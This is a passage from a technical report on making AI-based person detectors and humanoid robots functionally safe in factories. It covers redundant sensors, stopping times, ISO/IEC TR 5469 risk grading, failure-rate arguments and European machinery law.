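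The team borrowed its development process from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. A certificate under that specification may cover a company's processes rather than a detector. The first one issued by TÜV Rheinland (2026), for example, covers the management processes of a Chinese carmaker's development centre. Good processes make errors less likely, but a buyer still needs to know how often the finished detector misses people.

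When a manufacturer modifies a product that has already passed, DGUV Test examines only the differences from the tested version. This is sensible for a new cable or housing. A retrained network may also count as one changed part, but it can respond differently to people in any posture or light, as the experiments with random seeds showed. The manufacturer should therefore repeat all the detection trials after retraining.

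### A second sensor that fails for different reasons

One camera is unlikely to reach PL d on its own, so designers add other sensors. How much a second sensor helps depends on how well it detects the people the camera misses. With 20 entries an hour, PL d allows both sensors to miss the same entry at most once in 20 million entries. If the camera misses 1 in 100,000, the second sensor has to detect at least 99.5% of the people the camera misses.

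If the second sensor misses 1 person in 1,000, independently of the camera, the combined rate is 0.2 dangerous failures per million hours, well within the PL d limit. But a single cause, such as a stack of pallets in front of both sensors, can blind both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If such causes account for 5% of the camera's misses, the combined rate rises to about 10 per million hours, ten times the limit.

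Adding more cameras of the same kind removes only some common causes of failure. Kurzidem and colleagues mounted three on the ceiling, so that a person hidden from one may be visible to the others. This helps when a box or pillar blocks one camera's view, but not when the network fails to recognize a person in an unfamiliar suit, if all three cameras feed the same network.

A sensor that works on a different physical principle covers more cases, but each has its own weaknesses:

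- **Time-of-flight cameras** measure distance and do not depend on what a person looks like. IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes a vehicle system that combines one with a learned camera. If the two sit side by side, a splash of mud can cover both.
- **Radio badges** can reveal a worker behind a shelf. Automated Warehouse's *ELOKON launches ELOshieldAI to enhance industrial workplace safety* describes a forklift system that can use badges, a learned camera or both. A visitor without a badge depends entirely on the camera.
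- **Motion detection** by conventional software is the backup that Kurzidem and colleagues chose for unusual postures. It can notice someone bending down, but a person who lies motionless after a fall gives it no movement to detect.

How the system combines the signals matters as much as the choice of sensors. If either sensor can stop the robot alone, a miss by the network does no harm as long as the other sensor works. But the robot then also stops for every cart the second sensor detects, which removes the main advantage of the learned camera.

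If the network can overrule the second sensor when it classifies an object as a cart, the stop depends on the network again, and a person mistaken for a cart is unprotected. The same problem arises with the motion detector in the shared hall whenever an automated vehicle drives past. One solution is to identify the vehicles by conventional means, such as a position signal from a safety-rated controller, and to ignore movement only where a vehicle is known to be.

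### Self-tests and loss of signal

Protective systems normally work like the watchdog on the distillation column. The robot stops when it no longer receives the detector's regular "area clear" signal, so a broken cable has the same effect as a detected person. But a network that misses someone keeps sending that signal, so the robot doesn't stop.

Aiming for PL d, Huang and colleagues built their prototype from two identical computers that monitor each other. They have not had it certified. They deliberately caused four kinds of fault and measured how long the system took to detect them. The last column gives the distance a person walks in that time at 1.6 m/s.

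| Fault | Time to detection | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip hangs | 2 milliseconds | Less than 1 cm |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 milliseconds | 6 cm |
| Regular signal between the computers stops | 52 milliseconds | 8 cm |
| Sensor fails | 2.01 seconds | 3.2 m |

The team chose the two-second limit so that brief disturbances would not stop the robot. The other computer is supposed to keep monitoring in the meantime. But if one cause disabled the sensors of both computers, a person could cover more than the separation distance of 1.30 m before the system detected the failure. A designer should therefore either shorten the limit or include the two seconds in the reaction time for that fault. Because the computers have the same design, they may also share the network's blind spots, which none of these self-tests can find.

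Other self-tests check the camera's view. LUIS Technology says its camera automatically detects dirt on the lens. A fixed camera could also look for a mark on the floor, which would disappear from view if somebody knocked the camera out of position. To check the computer, the system can process a stored picture of a person at regular intervals and stop the robot if the network fails to detect them. The network must have recognised that picture when it was new, so this test can reveal later damage but can't show which people the network has always missed.

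Some faults show up only when a real person steps in front of the camera. The forklift guide requires drivers to check the camera and warning system before every shift. If they find a defect that makes the truck unsafe, the truck must stay out of service until someone repairs it.

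## Humanoid robots that are not safe when the power is cut

Detecting a person only helps if the robot can then respond safely. An industrial arm can do this easily because its base is bolted to the floor and springs close the brakes in its joints when the power goes off. It then stays where it is for as long as necessary, without electricity or software.

A humanoid robot stays upright on two legs only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Many times a second, a controller reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body and adjusts the motors to keep the robot's weight over its feet. If the power goes off, the legs give way and the robot falls. Even if brakes locked the knees and hips, the robot would topple if somebody bumped into it, or on its own if the joints locked in mid-step.

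If a robot 1.75 m tall falls like a stiff rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. A limp robot would probably fold up and land more slowly and closer to where it stood, but it could still injure anyone beside it.

### The fail-passive gap

Most machinery is fail-passive, meaning it becomes safe when it loses power, and the main machinery standards assume this. A standing humanoid stays safe only if its battery, motors, sensors and controller keep working, and one of these may have just failed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between the standards and balancing robots the "fail-passive gap".

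The researchers work for Siemens, which makes some of the safety equipment they used. They built a 3 m by 1.5 m cell in which a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree carries a small cube between two points along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. Everything outside the robot is conventional safety equipment that engineers can assess with existing methods, so anything they cannot assess must be inside the robot.

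The team compared its cell with a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop. Both have three parts:

| Part | Ordinary machine | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stop button | 0.9 | Light curtain or stop button |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two switches that cut the power | 1.5 | Radio link, software on the robot, balance controller |

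The ordinary machine's total of about 7.4 is better than PL e requires. The humanoid cell has no total because nobody has established a failure rate for the reaction part. The cell's detection and evaluation figures would also need recalculating for the components installed.

The balance controller would have to be extremely dependable. At 20 stops an hour, PL d would allow it one fall in 20 million.

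Siemens also put a software version of an industrial controller on the G1's own computer to receive the stop command and pass it to the balance controller. This gives safety engineers a standard interface. But the computer has no safety rating, so the interface has none either.

### From the light curtain to a standing robot

When someone breaks the beams, the stop takes six steps:

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
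|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| The safety controller evaluates it | 15–40 |
| The radio link transmits the command | 30–39, or up to 192 before a timeout |
| Software on the robot receives it | 5–20 |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The robot then stays stopped until an operator confirms that it may move again. If the radio link fails, the robot stops by itself when the timeout expires.

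Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with a radio delay of 39 milliseconds. With the full timeout of 192 milliseconds, the slowest values add up to almost 1.3 seconds, as long as the slowest of the team's own trials. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, and the robot may be walking towards them. In a cell this small, a light curtain at the edge would be too close to the robot in most or all of the workspace.

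An abrupt stop can tip a humanoid robot over, so braking harder does not necessarily help. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stop. The separation distance between the robot and people must therefore allow for the point in the stride when stopping takes longest.

The team ran repeated trials only for loss of communication. It interrupted the connection in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tested each three times. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials. With so few trials, the true share of stops that end in a fall could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The team has not yet reported stopping distances at different speeds, false alarms or long-term reliability, and it doesn't claim a performance level for the whole system.

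It tentatively classes the halt as a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems to fit better, because a category 1 stop ends with the power off and the G1 needs power to stay standing.

### Four candidate safe states

Standing still is only one way to make a humanoid safe. The times for sitting and falling below are rough estimates.

| Safe state | What must keep working | For how long | Balance controller |
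|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Battery, motors, sensors, controller | Until someone shuts the robot down safely | Must hold the robot upright throughout |
| Sitting or kneeling | The same | About 2 seconds, until the robot is down | Must lower the robot from any point in its stride |
| Guided fall | Motors, tilt sensor, falling controller | About 1 second | None, since balance is already lost |
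| Cleared zone | A barrier or enough empty floor | Whenever the robot is upright | None |

**Standing** is quick to reach but hard to maintain. In the Siemens cell, it depends on Unitree's proprietary balance controller, and nobody has established for safety purposes how that controller behaves under faults. It also depends on the battery. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, runs for 90 minutes on a charge, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

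**Sitting** takes longer, but a robot that is sitting stably is fail-passive because it no longer needs power to stay balanced. Digit 5 can stop or sit when it detects someone nearby. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. If detection takes 0.3 s and sitting down takes 2 s, a person walks 3.7 m before the robot is seated. The robot could also topple 1.75 m towards them on the way down, so it must detect them at least 5.4 m away, which it cannot do if they come round a corner 3 m away.

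**A guided fall** is a last resort. Ding and colleagues cite studies from 2002 and 2015 on falling motions that limit damage to the robot. Protecting a bystander is a different task because the controller would need to know where the person is and steer the fall away from them. A robot that stretches out its arms to protect its head could even hit someone farther away.

**A cleared zone** works even if everything in the robot fails. On an open floor, its radius must cover the robot's height (1.75 m) plus the distance a person walks during the fall (1.6 m), or about 3.4 m. The zone then takes up about 35 m², not counting any allowance for outstretched arms or the robot's own walking speed. A wall strong enough to stop a falling robot can stand much closer, because nobody can walk through it.

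### A learned stop and a learned warning

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a fallback controller that brings a G1 to the standing state, upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a fixed position. A second neural network, the monitor, estimates whether the fallback would succeed from the robot's present position, or, in the terms of the simplex architecture, whether the robot is still recoverable. The monitor can trigger the fallback before recovery becomes impossible.

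To train the monitor, the team recorded the robot fetching an object from a conveyor, then replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered the stop at each one. Across evenly sampled moments of the simulated task, about 29% of stops ended in a collision or a fall. The legs usually stood still while the upper body hit something, because the fallback controller moved the arms to their fixed position without accounting for the surroundings. The danger was greatest while the robot picked up or put down the object, which is also when a factory worker might be standing next to it.

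The monitor can be strict or lenient, depending on a threshold:

| Test | Unsafe moments recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strict | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, medium | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, lenient | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Recordings from the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The last row comes from only five runs, and the simulator again determined which moments were safe, so the result doesn't show how often the real robot would have stopped without a collision. A monitor that misjudges 30% of safe moments would also interrupt the work constantly.

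A change of floor could make the monitor less reliable. In another simulation, it detected 88.8% of unsafe moments under normal conditions but only 74.7% when the floor had more grip. On a high-friction floor, the robot's feet cannot slip slightly during an abrupt stop, so it tips over. A factory that lays rubber mats would have to test the monitor again.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe moments satisfies SIL 2. A 99% success rate is roughly the SIL 2 limit for safety functions needed at most about once a year. A monitor that judges a walking robot continuously must meet the hourly limit instead, which for SIL 2 is at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot entered one unsafe moment an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would fail about once a week. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both papers, and in the later one they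 write that such a monitor gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Humanoids are still rare in factories. Factories now use five million robots of all kinds, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms.

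Agility has one of the longer operating records. In September 2026, it reported more than 65,000 hours of operation and robots at nine customer sites, including those of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota in Canada. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below one in about 22,000 hours, which corresponds to PL a. Physical barriers also separated these robots from people, so the hours provide little evidence about safety in shared spaces.

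Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's safeguards developed. Its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with that controller. They later moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the on-board controller provides safety functions at PL d. By the Siemens team's reasoning, a rating for the controller that commands a stop does not cover the controller that keeps the robot upright. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby and kept the barriers.

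Digit 5 is the company's first model designed to work without them. GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its humanoid robots could fracture a human skull (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). He also alleges that a robot left a gash in a stainless steel door (Landymore, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*). The suit does not concern an injury to a worker. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance (dev.ua).

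### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025, covers safe design, protective measures and instructions for the robot, and its second part covers the robot's integration into a workplace. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover factories.

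The planned ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO now lists it at stage 30.20, when the committee comments on a draft, so a public enquiry and publication are still to come. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that work on a European version began in January 2026. The draft excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal. On the caliper line, it would cover a humanoid that carries cooled castings, but not the hazards from the molten metal if the robot carries a ladle. A second part will deal with integration.

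China is also writing standards. A draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the industry ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for mandatory standards, including some for mechanical and electrical safety. Meanwhile, the government wants to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, before most of these standards can exist.

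### Barriers or shared space

When a humanoid robot works behind a barrier, a fall damages only the robot and its load. Engineers can therefore stop it with an ordinary power cut, whose failure rate they can calculate. The gate should stay locked until the robot has sat down, so nobody enters while it can still fall. This arrangement doesn't rely on a learned person detector or a balance controller.

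Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that demonstrations without barriers are weak evidence that a robot is ready to work without them, because demonstrations show ideal conditions rather than the rare, confusing situations that decide whether a robot is safe. Bloomberg also describes legged robots as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

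The case for shared space is mainly economic. Daniel Diez of Agility argues that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 walls. If he means feet, the cells would take up about 2,800 m². Barriers also remove much of the reason for giving a robot a human shape, which is to let it use aisles and workstations built for people. Inside a cell, an arm or a wheeled robot can do many of the same jobs and is easier to make safe.

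Agility proposes an intermediate step, "cooperative safety", in which people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. Tech Briefs contrasts this with collaborative safety, which would allow a person and a robot to touch the same part at the same time. Cooperative safety saves floor space only if people and robots use the same floor at different times, because an open zone of 35 m² is almost twice as large as one of Diez's cells.

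It also reduces working time. Suppose a humanoid on the caliper line sits down whenever someone comes within 5.4 m, and each interruption lasts 30 seconds. With 20 approaches an hour, it would lose 10 minutes. Its person detector would also still have to recognise the worker in grey overalls.

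## Grading learned components by use and verifiability: ISO/IEC TR 5469

A factory needs evidence that its detector recognises the worker in grey overalls. How much it needs depends on whether anything else would stop the robot and whether engineers have an accepted way to check the detector. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), combines these two considerations into a grading for learned components. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical reprint.

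TR 5469 is non-binding guidance made up of explanations and examples. Established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid its use.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The proposal for part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes guidance written jointly by AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment round on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The specification was still under development in October 2026, when *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig,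 Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applied TR 5469 to refuelling ships.

### What part the component plays in safety

TR 5469 has six usage levels. The examples here come from the caliper line.

| Level | Role of the learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to a safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network detects people and stops the robot |
| A2 | Belongs to a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network estimates the wear of the robot's brake and informs a technician |
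| B1 | Only helps to develop a safety function that decides automatically | A language model helps write the program that stops the robot |
| B2 | Only helps to develop a safety function that does not decide automatically | A language model helps write the program that displays brake wear |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the robot so that a laser scanner seldom has to stop it |
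| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designer has separated the two | A network predicts next week's scrap on a computer with no link to the machine controls |

A usage level's letter does not always match the danger. If the technician replaces the brake only when the network at level A2 advises it, wear that the network misses can disable the stop. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the assessment of a diagnostic function can change with its importance. An error during development can be just as serious. Huang and colleagues' distance rule, which a language model helped derive, left out most of the distance a person walks while the robot brakes. That rule would be a B1 case if it were used in a finished safety controller.

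### How far existing standards can verify it

The other half of the grading is the technology class, which depends on how well engineers can check the component.

A component is in class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards. An example is a formula that predicts the melt temperature from three measurements and three coefficients. Even if an algorithm learned the coefficients, an engineer can check each one against the physics of the furnace.

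In class II, existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. The person detector would probably belong here, because testers can check its response to different postures, clothing and lighting even though nobody can review its millions of weights.

Class III covers components for which existing standards are insufficient and nobody can identify adequate additional methods. A robot controller that follows any typed instruction might belong here if its supplier disclosed neither the training data nor the limits of its behaviour.

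One product can contain parts from several classes. The software library that multiplies numbers for the person detector is ordinary code and can reach class I, while the trained network is in class II or III.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards | Existing standards plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No adequate methods known when the report appeared |
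| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

Learning during operation is possible only at level D. At all other levels, training has to end before the component goes into use.

The table has the same entry for a class II component at levels A1 and C. Developers have to work out the requirements for each level themselves, from general principles of risk reduction and the methods that TR 5469 collects. The grading therefore ranks uses by risk but doesn't specify how many more tests a detector that stops the robot needs than one that only slows it.

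### From training data to a decision

To find those requirements, developers look at the learned system in three stages: data acquisition, knowledge induction (mainly training) and output generation. At each stage, they choose the properties the system needs, find methods that address them, and set criteria for accepting the results.

A component can go wrong at any stage. A fault in data acquisition may cause a detector to miss a man in grey overalls because the training pictures contain nobody dressed like him. Two training runs with different random seeds can produce networks that fail on different inputs. Dropout left on after training affects only the generation of outputs, so better data would not fix the problem.

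TR 5469 describes a mobile warehouse robot whose cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software then builds a three-dimensional picture and stops the robot if something is too close. TR 5469 places the network at level A1 and in class II, the latter because it can list methods for every property it considers necessary, from robustness to a clear specification. To verify the network, for instance, developers should measure errors per pixel, image, sequence and dataset, get an independent review of the results, and decide in advance when testing is complete.

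The example includes no permitted miss rate or test results, so a developer could reach class II by listing suitable methods, even if the network later failed the tests.

An annex gives some idea of how the work could grow with the risk. It sorts methods into low, middle and high requirements, each including the ones before:

| Requirement | Coverage of the test data | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Some examples of every major risk factor | Repeated training and testing on different parts of the data |
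| Middle | Every pair of the most relevant risk factors | Training on images altered to mislead the network |
| High | A coverage rule for each risk, such as every combination of three factors | Calculating how far an input can change before the answer changes |

Suppose the person detector's testers vary five factors (posture, clothing, lighting, distance and concealment), with four variants of each. Four well-chosen situations can include every variant once. Covering every pair of variants takes 16 situations, every combination of three takes 64, and all combinations of five take 1,024. Even at the highest grade, testing each of the 64 situations once without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about 4.7%, which is far from enough for PL d. The annex doesn't convert its grades into PL or SIL.

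### Three architectural patterns

The drafters prefer a robust architecture to improvements in the learned component alone. They describe three patterns, which designers can combine.

A monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs or unsafe outputs and hand control to a conventional backup, as the watchdog on the distillation column does. If the monitor is also a learned component, the developer must justify assuming that it would not fail together with the component it monitors.

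A supervisor can restrict the component to safe actions, as the shield on the robot arm does. If the supervisor's limits are too tight, the learned component ends up behaving like the supervisor, and the factory gains nothing from it. Fixed output limits also work poorly for machines with inertia. Heating at 60% power is harmless in a cold furnace but may be dangerous when the metal is only five degrees below its maximum temperature, because the furnace walls keep giving off heat after the power falls.

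A system can also take a majority vote among several learned components. If three networks each miss 1% of people independently, the vote misses about one person in 3,400. If all three miss the same people, it still misses one in 100. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, such as separate development teams, different training data and different sensors.

### Four components on the caliper line

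All four components below use neural networks and would probably be in class II. Their usage levels depend on what surrounds them.

| Component | Level without an independent layer | Independent layer | Level with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect camera | D for hazards at the line | None needed for those hazards | D |
| Process controller | A1, if nothing else prevents overheating | Temperature limiter with its own sensor and power switch | C |
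| Robot planner | A1, if its path is all that keeps the arm away from people | Verified stop | C |
| Person detector | A1 | Laser scanner that stops the arm | C |

The defect camera shows a gap in the grading. TR 5469 follows the general functional safety standards, in which a safety function keeps the equipment in a safe state. A cracked caliper does not make the casting line unsafe, so the camera gets the least demanding level, although a driver may later be hurt. If the factory treats rejecting cracked calipers as a separate safety function, the camera moves to A1. The assessor must therefore name the hazard before assigning a level.

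The process controller remains at level C despite its output limits, because poor settings make the limiter act more often. If the limits run in the same program as the controller, one crash can disable both, so they do not count as an independent layer.

Level C is the safer choice for the planner. One could argue for level D because the proof behind the verified stop holds however badly the planner behaves, but the checker's computer and the brakes can still fail. If the planner steers towards people every minute, somebody is much more likely to be in the way when one of them fails.

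At level A1, the person detector would need test data for every hazardous situation and enough trials to support the required failure rate. At level C, its developers don't have to show that the detector meets PL d by itself, but they still need evidence of how often it misses people, because each miss leaves the scanner to stop the arm.

### What the factory must prove about the separation

TR 5469 mentions this kind of redesign as a way out when engineers cannot build a reliable test for a learned component. By separating the hazard from the component's influence, they effectively convert it to level C. Adding a scanner does not achieve this on its own. For the person detector, the factory has to show four things:

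1. The scanner can stop the arm whatever the detector outputs. No signal from the detector may mute the scanner, delay it or shrink its protected area.
2. The two share no part whose failure could disable both unnoticed. If they share a power supply, its failure must stop the arm. If they share a computer, a crash or overload of the detector must not slow the scanner's program.
3. The scanner meets PL d without any contribution from the detector.
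4. The scanner's distance calculation doesn't assume that the detector has already slowed the arm.

In the earlier separation-monitoring example, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needed a distance of 1.30 m. If the detector slows the arm to 0.25 m/s, the stopping time falls from 0.4 s to 0.1 s, and 0.56 m is enough. A factory short of space might therefore set the scanner to 0.56 m and gain 74 cm of floor on each side. But if the detector then misses someone, the arm is still at full speed when the scanner reacts, and it has too little room to stop. This puts the detector back at level A1, although the equipment is the same.

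The factory also has to check how often the process controller triggers the limiter. If the limiter's failure figure is based on at most about one activation a year, the figure is invalid for a controller that triggers the limiter every month.

### A hydrogen forecast at level D

Flehmig and colleagues applied the grading to a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads while a ship is being refuelled. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that concentration, an emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps. Shutdowns are costly, so the researchers want to warn operators early enough to reduce the flow or ventilate the room.

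The forecast has two steps. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings, and the system averages their estimates. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the concentration at any point in the room, with a range of uncertainty. The researchers trained and tested the system on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a 5.8 m channel with 29 sensors.

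The predicted concentration was wrong by 1.8 percentage points on average when the model was given the true leak size, and by 2.5 points when it was given the estimated size, which is all that operators would have. Flehmig and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with that of the sensors, which is 1 point. The 4% limit is a harder standard, because with an error of 2.5 points, a concentration forecast at 2% could turn out to be 4.5%, which is flammable. The average includes concentrations of up to about 31%, so errors near the limit may be smaller. But the model's 95% ranges were 12.8 points wide on average, so many of them must be too wide to tell an operator whether the limit is near.

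The system also severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second, for which it had little training data. It would therefore be least reliable in the most dangerous cases. The automatic shutdown would still work, because it uses conventional logic rather than the forecast.

For this reason, the researchers place the forecast at level D. Level C fits better because the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469 gives a change in how often a safety system has to act as its example of level C. A forecast that is too low could also reassure an operator who would otherwise have started the ventilation or pressed the manual shutdown button. Level C would impose further requirements on the model and require its training to end before use, whereas at level D existing safety measures are sufficient and the model may keep learning during operation.

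The forecast receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. This is acceptable if the designer can show that a fault in the copying cannot disturb the original signal. However, a sensor that reads too low would give both systems the same wrong value, so the forecast adds no protection against that fault. The design also includes a check for missing or frozen sensor signals and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers have not yet implemented either.

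### Can a network have a failure rate?

Typical AI accuracies fall far short of numerical targets tied to PL or SIL, though such targets would seem the simplest way to make requirements grow with risk. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, compare these targets with typical AI accuracies of 80% to 99%. They give the gap as a reason why railways do not use AI in safety-critical functions. Accuracy is measured per decision and the targets are in failures per hour, so comparing them requires a decision rate. At one critical decision an hour, a component with 99% accuracy would fail on average once every 100 hours, a thousand times the failure rate allowed for SIL 1.

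Critics object that such targets were designed for random hardware faults, such as worn relays, whereas a network's errors are systematic.

But the situations the network meets still vary by chance. If the man in grey overalls accounts for one in 10,000 approaches and there are 20 approaches an hour, the network fails about once every 500 hours, even though it always responds to him the same way. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges the dispute over failure probabilities for ordinary software but defends their use for machine learning, where uncertainty is inherent. TR 5469 takes a similar view: testing cannot give an absolute upper limit on errors, but it can give a confidence interval, provided the test data resemble the conditions of use.

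That condition weakens the reply considerably. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but its manufacturer can measure how the rate rises with temperature, whereas nobody has a similar curve for how a detector's miss rate changes with people's clothing. Even a correct calculation needs good information about how often each situation occurs in the factory, because TR 5469 suggests including more of the rare but dangerous situations in the data. Suppose half of the people in a test are crouching, and the detector misses 10% of them and 0.1% of those standing. The test average is 5.05%. If only 1% of people in the factory crouch, the miss rate there is 0.2%, but if a new task makes 20% of them crouch, it rises to 2.1%.

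Engineers can state their doubts about the data explicitly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does this for a network that detects cones and found 2,334 of 2,440. The method divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.9558

disbelief = 106 / 2,442 = 0.0434

uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 = 0.0008

The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, so the method adds more to account for doubts about the dataset. How much to add is a judgement, and at PL d even a small doubt dominates the result. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the test data do not represent the factory, and expects the detector to miss one person in 1,000 if they don't. That possibility alone adds one miss in 100,000 approaches, which is 200 times the limit of one in 20 million. More tests on the same kind of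 data would not reduce it.

The objection therefore does not rule out failure rates for networks, but engineers cannot use them like the rate on a relay's data sheet, because each applies only to one version of the network in one set of conditions. Meeting the strictest targets requires more knowledge of those conditions than a factory is likely to have.

### How requirements should scale with risk

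*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* makes the target achievable by deriving it from the whole system, including its backup. Suppose the factory accepts one accident from overheated metal in 1,000 years, and the limiter fails to act one time in 100. The learned process controller can then be allowed to cause dangerous overheating once in ten years. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 furnace-years without such an event, or one year on 30 furnaces. Without the limiter, it would take 3,000 furnace-years. This reduction holds only if the limiter fails independently of the controller.

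Limits on use are easier to enforce because an inspector does not need to measure a failure rate. The draft rule for medicines would exclude probabilistic models from critical work, and under TR 5469, there are no known adequate methods for class III components outside level D. But such limits depend heavily on where the boundary is drawn, as the hydrogen forecast shows. A ban on learned components throughout a robot cell would also remove the detector that slows the arm, even though that detector makes the cell safer when the scanner is already sufficient. It works better to limit what a component is allowed to decide than to limit the technology.

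The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 relies more on graded evidence. Its part on developing individual technologies, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems*, appeared in July 2025. Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* described the approach while the rule was still evolving. Developers analyse the risks and give each requirement a "trustworthiness performance level", a single scale for concerns that can include safety, security, privacy and usability. They then collect evidence in every phase of development and combine it in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough.

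This approach can cover faults whose rate nobody can measure, such as poorly labelled training images. Putzer and Wozniak cite a review of 34 software methods in the car standard ISO 26262, which found that most could apply to machine learning and seven needed adaptation.

However, good development does not guarantee a particular behaviour. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, a mailing-list post critical of the draft of TR 5469, Ladkin (2022) points to research in which networks trained on the same data in different orders behaved differently. Two such networks could be documented equally thoroughly and still have different blind spots. Rating several concerns on a single scale is also risky, because strong evidence on privacy does not protect a worker whom the detector misses.

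The numerical target for the whole safety function should therefore come first, because a complete set of documents may still not be enough to meet it. For PL a, a learned component can meet the target through testing, since 30,000 representative hours without a dangerous failure take about four months on ten machines. For PL d, the same argument requires 342 machine-years without a dangerous failure, and even then small doubts about the data undermine it. At that level, the designer has to restrict what the component decides until a conventional layer provides most of the risk reduction. Graded evidence is still worth collecting for the restricted component, because a detector that often misses people makes the scanner stop the arm more often. But the factory should not use that evidence to justify removing the scanner.

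## European machinery law and its 2026 change

TR 5469 is voluntary, but from 20 January 2027 machines placed on the European Union (EU) market must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It also covers companies that build machines for their own use, so the caliper factory counts as the manufacturer if it assembles its own robot cell. The AI Act of 2024 sets more detailed requirements for learned components. In July 2026 the EU changed how the two laws apply together.

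### Who has to check the machine

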